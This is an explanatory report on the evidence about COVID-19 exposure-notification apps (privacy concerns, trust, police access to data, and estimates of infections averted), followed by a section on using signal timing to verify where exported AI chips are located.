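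Surveys that report larger figures have usually counted only people who refused or didn't download the app. In a British survey of 12,434 people before the national app came out, *Belief of having had unconfirmed Covid-19 infection reduces willingness to participate*, 67.2% of those who would refuse the app gave privacy as the reason. Only about 17% of respondents refused outright, so those who refused over privacy were about 12% of the whole sample. In *One year of digital contact tracing*, Al-Haboubi, Exley and colleagues (2023) found that worry about privacy was the most common reason for not downloading the British app in October 2020, at 40.0%. About half of their sample had the app, so this was at most a fifth of smartphone users. By September 2021 the figure had fallen to 24.3%, and more people said they simply didn't want to use the app.

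People may not give their real reason for refusing an app, since privacy is a more respectable objection than not wanting an app to tell them to stay at home. Even so, the share of non-downloaders who said they didn't want to be told to stay at home rose from 6.5% to 12.9% over the year. Some people would have refused an app whatever its privacy guarantees. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* cites an international study in which 37% of people said no even to an app with flawless data protection.

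### Why one-off and repeated surveys can disagree

Cross-sectional surveys, which question people only once, nearly always find that people who worry about privacy are less keen on using the apps than people who don't. According to the review *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*, 12 of the 13 studies that measured concern about privacy or security found a significant link with adoption.

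Surveys can link privacy worries to lower app use even if worry has no effect. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people distrust the government, and 300 of those 400 worry about privacy, compared with 120 of the other 600. Suppose also that only trust affects who installs the app, and that 25% of the distrustful and 60% of the rest do so. Then 35% of the worried install it (147 of 420), compared with 54% of the unworried (313 of 580). A survey would show a 19-point gap, but removing everyone's worry would add no users. Causation can also run the other way, if people refuse the app for some other reason and later settle on privacy as the explanation.

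A longitudinal survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can measure their privacy worries before they decide whether to use the app. This helps rule out the possibility that the decision caused the worry. Something else, such as distrust, could still cause both, and the survey can account for that only if researchers also measure it or track how each person's worry changes.

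Masel and colleagues cite one longitudinal study as finding no causal relationship between privacy concern and adoption. In that study, *Exploring the competing influences of privacy concerns and positive beliefs* (2021), Fox, Clohessy and colleagues surveyed 1,109 Irish adults before the country launched its app in July 2020, and 405 of them again afterwards. They estimated that, before launch, a rise of one standard deviation in the belief that everyone would benefit from the app raised people's intention to use it by 0.60 standard deviations. The equivalent estimates for privacy concern were −0.04 before launch and −0.06 after it, and neither differed significantly from zero.

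That is weak evidence for "no causal relationship". The sample was small, the outcome was what people said they intended to do, and the privacy questions were about mobile apps in general.

The same team later analysed the same 405 people, this time using a question about how private they thought this particular app was. *Investigating Citizens' Acceptance of Contact Tracing Apps* (Fox, van der Werff and colleagues, 2024) reports effects before launch of 0.25 for perceived privacy and 0.59 for trust in the app. After launch, the direct effect of perceived privacy shrank to 0.04, and it mattered only through the intentions people had already formed. The people and the timing were the same in both analyses, but the different question changed the result. Many people dislike what apps in general do with their data and install them anyway.

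Surveys of actual use don't clearly rank privacy concern against trust in the government either. *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology* (Horvath, Banducci and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,500 adults in England. Privacy concern strongly predicted not using the app in November 2020. Trust in the government didn't predict use then, but it did predict which non-users had taken up the app by March 2021.

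Masel and colleagues claim that trust in government predicts adoption more strongly and consistently than privacy. They cite five studies. In one, by Al-Haboubi and colleagues, people who were less trusting of government information had 0.38 times the odds of having the app. Trust probably mattered more in most places, but the evidence doesn't justify dismissing privacy.

### What people believed about the apps

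The privacy argument also depended on people knowing what the design did, and many didn't. Horvath and colleagues asked their English respondents who would have access to the app's data. Roughly three quarters of those who wrongly named the police were non-users, although non-users made up 59% of the sample. About 40% of users also wrongly believed that the app collected their exact location. Some non-users may have formed their beliefs after refusing the app, but either way the reassurance had not reached them.

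The public argument about design may even have done harm, because experts who argue in public about which app is safest also suggest to everyone else that there is something to fear. Exley and colleagues note that critical news coverage in Britain often narrowed the debate to what the authorities might learn from people's phones.

Few people can check a protocol, so most have to judge whoever offers it. In the Irish data, trust in the app and belief in its privacy were correlated at 0.85, which suggests that people hardly told them apart. The best predictor of trust in the app was what people thought of the government's motives. *The Dutch COVID-19 Contact Tracing App (the CoronaMelder)* reports that surveys in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands also found that privacy worries went together with distrust of the national government or health authority.

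*Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020) reports an experiment from May 2020 in which 1,504 British adults saw five pairs of imaginary apps and chose which of each pair they would install. People chose an app with a central database run by the National Health Service (NHS) in 55.9% of its comparisons, one with a central database run by the UK government in 45.9%, and a decentralised app in 47.6%. Moving the database from the government to the NHS raised an app's share by ten points, while decentralising it raised the share by less than two. The choices were hypothetical, and the NHS was unusually popular at the time, but decentralisation, the engineers' main concern, seems to have been a minor one for the public.

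Some people feared or distrusted the government or health authorities for reasons that encryption doesn't address. Landau describes immigrants in the United States who feared that using government health care could cost them a green card, and Black Americans whose distrust of health authorities came from decades of discriminatory treatment.

### Fifteen months of the NHS app

In January 2026 Exley and colleagues published a study of how support for the NHS app changed over time. The polling company YouGov recruited 2,023 smartphone users aged 18 to 79 in England and Wales and surveyed them in eight rounds between October 2020 and December 2021, adding 1,198 people in the sixth. By the last round, 61% of the original sample were still answering. In each round, people rated their support for the app from 1 to 5, and the researchers sorted them into groups with a statistical method called latent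 class analysis.

Support fell by about half over the period, and much of the loss came early. Between mid-October and mid-November 2020, as England entered its second lockdown, the "completely supportive" group shrank from 36% of respondents to 21%. Overall support recovered slightly, from 40% in November to 44% in February, then declined again.

Trust in the government's ability to control the virus was one of the clearest predictors of support. In the first round, people with little or no trust had about a fifth the odds of being in the most supportive group rather than the least supportive one, compared with people who had more trust. By the last round, they had about a third the odds. But trust rose and fell during these months while support mostly declined, so trust can't be the whole explanation.

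Privacy explains the decline even less well, since the app was decentralised throughout. Exley and colleagues suggest several other causes. Early users received "ghost notifications", alerts with no follow-up. In July 2021 the Delta variant set off so many alerts that newspapers spoke of a "pingdemic" and often blamed the app, although it was responding to a real rise in infections. The end of compulsory venue check-in that month removed a practical reason to have the app.

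Some survey respondents may have been rating the idea of such apps rather than the one on their phones. The researchers also can't be sure whether support led people to install the app or installing it made them more supportive, though they think the first is more likely because most users installed it around the launch.

### The QR-code puzzle

Most people in Australia said they always checked in at venues, even though the check-in systems recorded their name, phone number, location and time of arrival. If fear of surveillance had been the main obstacle, people should have resisted check-in more than the Bluetooth apps.

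Masel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that check-in recorded only that someone was in a public place, which other people could see anyway, whereas Bluetooth also recorded who met whom in private. The other, which they call simpler, is that everyone understands writing down a name and number, but a decentralised protocol is harder to understand, so adding privacy protections could reduce trust.

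The mistaken beliefs in England fit the simpler explanation. Someone who thinks a Bluetooth app tracks their exact location and reports to the police will see scanning a code at a pub door as the less invasive option, although it is actually the more invasive one.

Compulsion also led some people to install the apps. Among people who installed the British app after the first few weeks, the most common reason was needing to scan a code to enter a venue (35.3%). Only 16.3% of these later installers felt completely comfortable storing data in the app, compared with 33.5% of the early ones. Many of them seem to have had doubts about privacy but installed it anyway.

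### When the police wanted the data

Contact records interest people other than doctors. Landau points out that the records can show that someone met a friend who works for a competitor, or that a person on parole saw someone they shouldn't have.

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for Singapore's TraceTogether, said that its data was purely for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan then admitted that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise. The police had already used the data in a murder investigation. In February parliament passed a law that confirmed the police's power to use the data but limited it to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape.

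The disclosure didn't visibly reduce uptake, which kept rising through January and February. But by then people expected to need TraceTogether to enter a shopping mall. Many infected users later failed to upload their contacts, but nobody has shown that police access to the data was the reason.

Western Australia had a similar row in June 2021 over its compulsory check-in app, SafeWA. The state had assured people that only contact tracers would use the records, but police had obtained them in at least two investigations, including one into the murder of a motorcycle-gang leader. That month parliament passed a law to stop police from obtaining them. Check-in stayed compulsory, so the number of users would be a poor measure of trust.

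Police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in November 2021 obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca, a private check-in app, even though German law restricted check-in data to contact tracing. They got the data through the local health office. Luca encrypted its records so that the venue and the health office both had to help unlock them, but according to the company, the health office bypassed this protection by simulating an infection. Prosecutors apologised. In the following months, several German states let their Luca contracts lapse, and the company moved into restaurant payments. The scandal was probably not the only cause, because health offices had found little use for the data.

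### Necessary but not sufficient?

Engineers who favoured decentralised apps can reasonably say that these cases prove their point, since data that was never collected can't be misused. A statute that a minister had forgotten overrode Singapore's promise, and officials in Mainz bypassed a law already in force. Under GAEN, the police had no server they could ask for contact records. If they seized Bob's phone and managed to extract the log, they would find random identifiers, which they could not link to Alice without also getting her keys.

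On this view, strong privacy was necessary for the apps to earn trust, but not sufficient. The surveys can't rule this out, because they compare worried and unworried people who were offered the same app. They don't show how many more people would have refused an app that sent their contacts to a government server. A police scandal involving a voluntary national app might have driven away nearly all its users within weeks.

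The claim that strong privacy was necessary goes too far as a general rule, though. Almost everyone in Singapore ended up with TraceTogether, which was not decentralised, and Australians accepted check-in. The claim is more plausible for a voluntary app in a country where many people distrust the government. France comes closest to a test, because its StopCovid app was voluntary and centralised. Few people used it, but few people used many of the decentralised apps either, and according to the Dutch study, the French complained that the app seemed uninteresting and ineffective.

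Masel and colleagues would keep the decentralised design but change how governments explain it. They would have governments tell people that users control what leaves their phones, and stop describing privacy as a trade-off with effectiveness, since the public might conclude that a private app can't work. Doubt about effectiveness did lose users in England, where people who said they needed transparent evidence that the app worked were more likely to have stopped using it by March 2021. That evidence was harder to produce because the app sent so little data to the health authority.

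## Did the apps reduce infections, and why is the answer disputed?

The British app probably prevented a few hundred thousand infections in its first three months. Other apps seem to have prevented far fewer, and few countries published an estimate. Two overlapping teams produced most of the British evidence. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers October to December 2020, and *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) covers the app's first year. Both papers rely on assumptions about what people did after an alert, and a sceptic can reasonably make different ones.

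### Six points of failure

Suppose Bob infects Alice, and Alice would go on to infect a third person, Carol. Masel and colleagues list six things that must all go right for an app to protect Carol:

1. Bob has the app running when he meets Alice.
2. Alice has it running too.
3. Alice's phone records the meeting and scores it as risky.
4. Bob gets a positive test result soon enough.
5. The alert goes out quickly after the result.
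6. Alice changes her behaviour in time.

If the steps are independent, the share of onward infections that the app prevents is the product of the six success rates. The app lowers the effective reproduction number, R, by the same share. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when it falls below 1. If every step succeeds at the same rate *p*, the reduction in R is *p*⁶:

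| Success rate at each step | Reduction in R |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Halving the success rate from 80% to 40% makes the benefit 64 times smaller. If R would be 1.3 without an app, an app with an 80% success rate lowers it to 0.96, just enough to shrink the outbreak, while one with a 40% success rate leaves it almost unchanged.

No app outside Singapore came near 80% at every step, but detection was one of the better steps. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* measured a technical efficacy above 80% for the first version of Norway's app, assuming an even split between iPhones and Android phones. It also estimated that at least 11% of the high-risk contacts were chance encounters that manual tracers would probably have missed.

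Testing was a worse problem because undiagnosed infections could not trigger alerts. The Office for National Statistics estimated that, during the British app's first year, 1.5 to 3 times as many people were infected as the official case counts showed, so between a third and two thirds of infected people had a positive test on record.

People who tested positive and received a code often didn't use it to warn others. In a controlled experiment on the Spanish island of La Gomera, where the health service was not overwhelmed, only 64% of people who received a code entered it. More than a third of the islanders had adopted the app, a high rate for a voluntary app. If a third of people use an app and mix at random, both people have it in 11% of meetings. If 64% of users enter their codes, the app can warn people about 7% of meetings, before accounting for missed detections, missed diagnoses or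 people who ignore the alert.

The last step, acting on an alert, may have been the weakest. Masel and colleagues cite estimates that 11% of people in the UK quarantined on all the recommended days and that 28% of people without symptoms in Norway did so for at least one day. Among Dutch app users the figure was 40%, and British app users also followed quarantine much better than the British public as a whole. Full quarantine is a strict measure, though, since someone who skips a party or wears a mask after an alert also infects fewer people. Of the alerted people who answered a survey in Washington state, 40% intended to get tested and 67% to watch for symptoms. In a follow-up survey, 58% said they had been tested and 84% said they had watched for symptoms, but fewer people replied, and those who did were probably more conscientious.

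Quarantine also cost people money. Some European countries gave quarantine pay to people called by a contact tracer but not to people alerted by an app. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that a lack of financial and practical support made it harder for people to comply with isolation rules.

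### Why uptake counts twice

An app covers a meeting only if both people use it, so the share of meetings covered rises with the square of uptake. Doubling uptake from 25% to 50% quadruples coverage, from about 6% to 25%.

Wymant and colleagues estimated that raising app uptake by 20 percentage points everywhere would have cut British cases in November and December 2020 by a further 24%. In the same model, raising adherence to quarantine by 20 points would have cut cases by about 7%, and getting test results a day sooner would have cut them by less than 4%. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, a modelling study, found that digital alerts worked very well when everyone took part, but that even small drops in participation raised R substantially.

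An app's coverage rises smoothly with uptake, so there is no minimum uptake below which it does nothing. Masel and colleagues complain of "an odd obsession" in the press with 60% as the level an app had to reach. An app with 60% uptake covers 36% of meetings and one with 30% covers 9%, which is much less but still useful.

Clustering of users raises coverage above the square, and the size of the gain can be worked out. Suppose two towns of equal size have uptake of 45% and 5%, and nobody travels between them. Average uptake is 25%, but coverage is 20.25% in one town and 0.25% in the other, which averages 10.25% instead of 6.25%. In general:

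- coverage = (average uptake)² + variance of uptake between groups

Here the variance is 0.04, which accounts for the missing four percentage points. Real groups mix, so the true gain is smaller than in this example. The formula also suggests that a health authority with a limited budget may do better to concentrate users on a campus or in a hospital than to spread them across the country. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* also suggests using the apps for particular groups.

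### Two estimates for one autumn

Wymant and colleagues estimated the effect of the British app in two ways. The first is a model that multiplies five quantities for each day:

- the number of alerts
- the share of alerted people who were infected
- the share of their onward infections that quarantine could still prevent when the alert arrived
- how well people quarantined
- the number of cases in the chain of infection that each alerted person would otherwise have started

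The app sent about 1.7 million alerts in those three months, and about 6% of the people who got one later reported a positive test. Manual tracers found a similar rate, 6.9%, among the close contacts they reached. The team assumed that 45.5% of alerted people quarantined fully and another 31% partly, with half the effect, which gives an overall effectiveness of 0.455 + (0.31 × 0.5) = 0.61. The model's central estimate was 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.

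About 102,000 infected people got an alert (6% of 1.7 million), so the model's estimate works out to nearly three cases averted by the app for each of them. Most of those would have been infections further down the chain, which nobody could observe.

The second method compared the 338 local authorities of England and Wales. In the middle half of them, uptake ranged from 24% to 32%. A simple comparison would mislead, because high-uptake areas were richer and more rural, and people there may also have been more careful. The team checked for this with a placebo test and found that an area's later uptake was linked to its case numbers *before* the app came out, when the app could not have had any effect.

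They therefore compared each authority only with neighbours in the same fifth of the country when ranked by earlier case numbers, which removed the link with earlier cases. They also adjusted for income, poverty and how rural each area was. In this comparison, each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, versus 0.8% in the model. This gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted, with a 95% confidence interval of 317,000 to 914,000.

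Wymant and colleagues think the true effect lies between the two estimates. The comparison may be too high if areas that took up the app also became more cautious in other ways that autumn. The model may be too low if people with the app kept their distance from others to avoid an alert, since it counts only what happened after alerts. Matching areas in other ways also changed the comparison's result, giving overall effects between 2.8% and 4.4% per percentage point of uptake, and one of these methods linked higher uptake of the app's first version with slightly *more* cases. The lower estimate seems safer for the effect of the alerts themselves.

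The best evidence that the app had any effect comes from an update on 29 October 2020, which lowered the risk threshold and led the app to send 2.9 times as many alerts per case. In the comparison of areas, the effect of each percentage point of uptake then rose from 1.1% to 2.7%. It is hard to see why differences in wealth or caution would suddenly matter more than twice as much. This evidence is not conclusive, because England entered a lockdown days later and the more infectious Alpha variant spread soon afterwards. The model's estimate rose by a similar factor, but it would have risen whether or not the app worked, because the number of alerts is one of its inputs.

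Several members of the team had a stake in the answer. One was the app's lead scientist, two worked for contractors on its data analysis, and others had advised the health department.

### How a small cut in R adds up

The model's total is about 13% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred that autumn. This looks far too high for an app that 28% of people used, if the six points of failure are right. A rough calculation with British figures shows how both can be true:

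- both people have the app: 0.28² = 0.078
- the infected person gets a positive test: 0.5
- they agree to warn their contacts: 0.72
- quarantine prevents onward infection: 0.61
- product: about 0.017

The app would have lowered R by roughly 1.7% in every generation of infections, and these reductions compound. Wymant and colleagues use an average of 5.5 days between one infection and the next, which gives about 16 generations in three months. If infections would otherwise have stayed level, the last generation would have been 24% smaller (0.983¹⁶ = 0.76), and total cases over the period would have been 13% lower.

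The close match with the model is partly luck. The calculation leaves out missed detections and late alerts, which would lower the result, and clustering, which would raise it. But it does show why a tiny effect on each transmission can avert many cases, and why such totals are fragile, since a small error in R also compounds.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without the app, as do both British evaluations. But the government might have imposed restrictions earlier as cases rose, which would have prevented some of the same infections. The app's benefit would then have been fewer days of lockdown, which nobody has estimated.

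### The first year, and other countries

Kendall and colleagues applied a similar five-part model to the British app's first year, when the app sent 7 million alerts. They estimated that it averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1,400,000), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). The ranges come from varying the assumptions, mainly about how much an alert reduced people's risky contacts. The central estimates assumed a 60% reduction until mid-May 2021 and 40% after that, when many people were vaccinated and the rules had loosened.

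The researchers couldn't repeat the comparison between areas because, by spring 2021, people were travelling more and immunity from vaccines and past infection made case numbers harder to compare. The figure of 1 million cases therefore rests on the model alone, and much of it depends on how people behaved in months when the press was mocking the app.

Canada's estimate is much smaller. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, used the same kind of model for six provinces between March and July 2021. They put cases averted at between 6,284 and 10,894, or 1.6–2.9% of the cases recorded there. They also gathered estimates for other places:

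| Place and period | Cases averted | Deaths averted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, Oct–Dec 2020 (model) | 284,000 | 4,200 | Wymant and colleagues |
| England and Wales, Oct–Dec 2020 (comparison of areas) | 594,000 | 8,700 | Wymant and colleagues |
| England and Wales, Sept 2020–Sept 2021 (model) | about 1,000,000 | 9,600 | Kendall and colleagues |
| Netherlands, Oct 2020–May 2021 | 45,088 | 271 | Sun and colleagues |
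| Washington state, Dec 2020–Apr 2021 | 8,547 | 40–115 | Sun and colleagues |
| Six Canadian provinces, Mar–July 2021 | 6,284–10,894 | 57–101 | Sun and colleagues |

The Canadian result adds little independent evidence that alerts worked. Sun and colleagues had no Canadian data on how many alerted people were infected or how well they quarantined, so they assumed that values from the British and Washington studies also applied to Canada.

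Newfoundland and Labrador, where 22.8% of people used the app, has been cited as evidence that wide adoption works. The province recorded 439 cases and 564 alerts, and the app averted 172 to 298 cases according to the model. Under the most favourable assumptions, 34 of the alerted people (6%) were infected, and quarantine prevented about a third of their onward infections. That is equivalent to stopping 11 chains of infection completely, so each chain would have had to reach about 27 people to account for 298 averted cases. The same calculation for Ontario gives about 7 people per chain. The high figure for Newfoundland therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption about how cases would have grown in a province with a small outbreak.

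These numbers are also hard to compare, because researchers haven't agreed on a measure. The British estimates are 13% and 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred that autumn. Sun and colleagues divide the same estimates by all the cases recorded in the UK by July 2021 and get 5% and 10%. By that measure, Canada's 1.6–2.9% falls to 0.4–0.8%. They looked for evidence on apps in 47 places and found reports based on direct access to app data for only eight besides Canada. Three of those eight reports estimated cases averted.

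Australia's COVIDSafe app never got far enough to make a large national estimate of its effect worthwhile. Masel and colleagues write that it had a respectable number of early downloads but "languished once it became apparent that it failed at other steps".

### What the privacy design hid

Each British phone with the app sent one small packet of data a day to a health service server. Packets from the same phone weren't linked, so researchers couldn't follow the phones that received an alert to see how many later reported a positive test. They could see only how many recently alerted phones reported a positive test on a given day, and had to work backwards using estimated delays.

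Other facts never reached the server. Researchers couldn't tell whether a contact tracer had also called an alerted person, or whether someone had deleted the app after an alert and later tested positive. They knew users' locations only from the postcode districts users entered. If someone entered positive results on several days, each one could count as a new case.

Even basic numbers were uncertain. Wymant and colleagues put regular users at 16.5 million and called this a lower bound because some Android phones were failing to report. After an update in December 2020 fixed the data, the count settled at about 13.5 million. The first evaluation reported that 72% of people agreed to warn their contacts, while the second reported 40–55%. Consent may have fallen over the year, but a change that large would greatly affect the result.

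Looking back in 2026, Kendall attributes much of the uncertainty in the first evaluation to how the app preserved privacy and the limited data it collected. The Canadian app did not begin collecting many of the statistics a model needed until February 2021, seven months after it launched in Ontario.

Besides privacy, the way the app was released made its effect hard to measure. The health service launched it throughout England and Wales on a single day, 24 September 2020. If it had released the app in randomly chosen areas a few weeks before the rest, researchers could have compared ordinary case counts without collecting more data from phones. But that would have withheld a potentially life-saving tool from some areas during a rising epidemic, and infections crossing between areas would have blurred the result. The government did trial the first app on the Isle of Wight, but learned little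 about the app from it. The epidemic there improved markedly, but the island's new testing and tracing programme had started at the same time, and no data could separate the effects of the two.

Researchers also used the British app's data to estimate R at least five days earlier than other methods allowed. They found from records of 7 million contacts that the length of an exposure strongly affected the risk of transmission, and that households made up about 6% of contacts but 40% of transmissions. The household finding is mixed evidence for the app's effect. It suggests that the app's risk scores picked up real danger, but people usually hear about a positive test at home without an app.

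### "It worked" and "it failed"

Kendall calls the British results "impressive achievements for a new technology built at speed", but other researchers are more doubtful. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* calls the apps' efficacy at around 20% uptake "quite limited" and attributes this partly to their decentralised design. *Checking Contact Tracing App Implementations with Bespoke Static Analysis* reports that more than a year after the apps' release, there was still little evidence that they had meaningfully reduced infection. The review *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* describes their effectiveness as still unclear, despite some early signs of it.

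The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. In spring 2020, scientists hoped that digital tracing could stop the epidemic. Kendall recalls their finding that, with no delays, isolating about half of cases and half of their contacts would bring growth to zero. None of the voluntary apps came close. Masel and colleagues judge the apps by whether they could contain a pandemic, and conclude that in most places the apps fell short of their promise. By that standard, an app that prevented 13% of cases failed. Kendall would still consider it a good investment if it saved thousands of lives. The systematic review *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* supports both positions. It found that only near-universal use, along with other measures, could contain an epidemic, but that lower uptake still made epidemics smaller than no app at all.

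People also disagree about whether the apps' failures were inherent to the technology. The study *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* found bottlenecks that researchers had also reported elsewhere, but concluded that these did not necessarily reflect limits of the technology. *Answers in the App Store?* (2023), a policy briefing from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, similarly concluded that the apps had shown digital contact tracing to be feasible and had produced some positive results.

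The evidence that alerts reached the right people is fairly strong. Throughout the British app's first year, alerted users were at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 in England was to test positive. At the peak in May 2021, they were 26 times as likely. Some of that gap may be because alerted users were more likely to get tested, since the app encouraged them to book a test from spring 2021.

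The weakest part of the evidence is how well people quarantined after being notified. The British surveys that Wymant and colleagues consulted found rates of proper adherence from 11% to more than 80%, and the team used 61% as a compromise. Their model multiplies five quantities, including this one, so its result changes in direct proportion to it. At 11%, the estimate of 284,000 averted cases would fall to about 51,000, and at 80% it would rise to about 370,000.

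## How can an AI chip prove where it is?

The exposure-notification apps judged distance by the strength of a Bluetooth signal, which changed with how people held their phones. The leading proposal for locating AI chips instead measures how long a signal takes to travel. A chip's owner can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light, so the travel time puts an upper limit on how far away the chip is.

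### The smuggling problem

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. Ansari points out that the rules assume somebody can check where a chip goes after its sale but provide no way to do so.

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each sale is a chance to divert the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes a common method, in which a shell company buys chips in a country outside the export controls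 and sends them on. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Nobody knows how many chips get through. Tavenner reports an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, modelled only 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, so its figures aren't directly comparable with counts of chips.

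| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Tavenner | 2024–25 | over 450,000 chips | not given |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate's range is wide because the evidence is thin. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in documented cases. The true total would be about 600,000 if half of all smuggling stayed hidden, and 3 million if 90% did, which is far above the top of Epoch AI's range.

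Other evidence is no stronger. CNAS found online listings for smuggled chips that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That sixfold gap is large, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country.

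### Five ways to check

BIS already relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers abroad. In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of doing better in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They sorted the methods into five families:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the site
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in hardware for examination
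- video inspections, in which the owner shows the chips on camera
- inventory management tools, which are software for keeping track of equipment
- geolocation, which works out a chip's position from signals

The three main ways to locate a chip are to use GPS satellites, to infer its position from the networks it connects to, and to have trusted servers time how long signals take to reach it and return. CSET calls the timing method ping-based location verification.

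The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest did not meet the security criterion, and some also did not meet those for verifiability or accuracy.

Security was the common failing. In a video inspection, the party being inspected holds the camera, and an inventory tool runs on that party's computers. GPS signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also preferred timing to GPS. Timing is much less precise, but it is harder to fake and still precise enough for export control.

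### One ping, step by step

Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, buys an AI chip under an export licence. To check the chip's location, the verifier rents a server in Singapore, about 25 km away. Engineers call such a server a landmark.

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it puts a private key inside and records the matching public key.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
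3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature with the public key.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.
6. Landmarks in other cities do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their limits.

The signature shows that the reply came from something holding that chip's key. The random number shows that the reply is new, since nobody could have recorded a valid answer before the landmark generated the number.

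Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

- maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km. If a chip in Johor replies to Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a slow reply of 15 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 km, well short of China.

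Precision matters more near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to measure a round trip below about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy requires a total timing error below about a third of a millisecond (32 km ÷ 100 km per millisecond of round trip = 0.32 milliseconds).

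### Where the milliseconds go

Real replies take longer than the formula suggests because cables don't run in straight lines, busy routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* therefore want the chip to sign the ping in its own security layer and return it as soon as possible.

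The verifier can remove much of the noise by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply. If four pings take 9, 3, 14 and 5 milliseconds, it can use the 3, because congestion can only slow a signal down.

The verifier can also calibrate by timing signals between landmarks whose positions it already knows. Calibration is an early step in an unsigned paper also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which drew on interviews with seven professors. Calibrating makes the location estimate more precise but less certain. Suppose traffic around Singapore usually covers only 120 km per millisecond because of indirect routes. At that speed, a 3-millisecond round trip suggests the chip is within 180 km. But a chip with an unusually direct cable could reply just as fast from up to 300 km away.

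Strictly speaking, even a 300 km limit is too low. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so if the owner used a radio link for the whole route, the chip could be up to 450 km away. The extra distance doesn't matter for telling Malaysia from China, but it could near a border. A verifier has to decide whether it wants the chip's most likely location or a distance limit that holds even if the owner cheats.

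Good worldwide accuracy would take fewer than 500 landmarks, according to AI Frontiers, and a system focused on smuggling routes would need even fewer. The chips might not need new hardware. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who worked on the contact-tracing apps before he turned to chips, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia could add the function through a firmware update, and he didn't think this would be much work.

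### What a ping reveals

A landmark can determine which chip replied, when, and its maximum possible distance. Like any server, it also receives the internet address that the reply came from. It gets no information about the data or program running on the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same point. That is true of a single landmark, but several together can narrow the area to a city.

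This privacy also limits what a location check can detect. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a chip's location reveals little about who controls it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American firm's cloud customers, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train a model. Either way, it would reply in the same few milliseconds. The check would also never flag a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, so restrictions on remote access would need some other kind of check.

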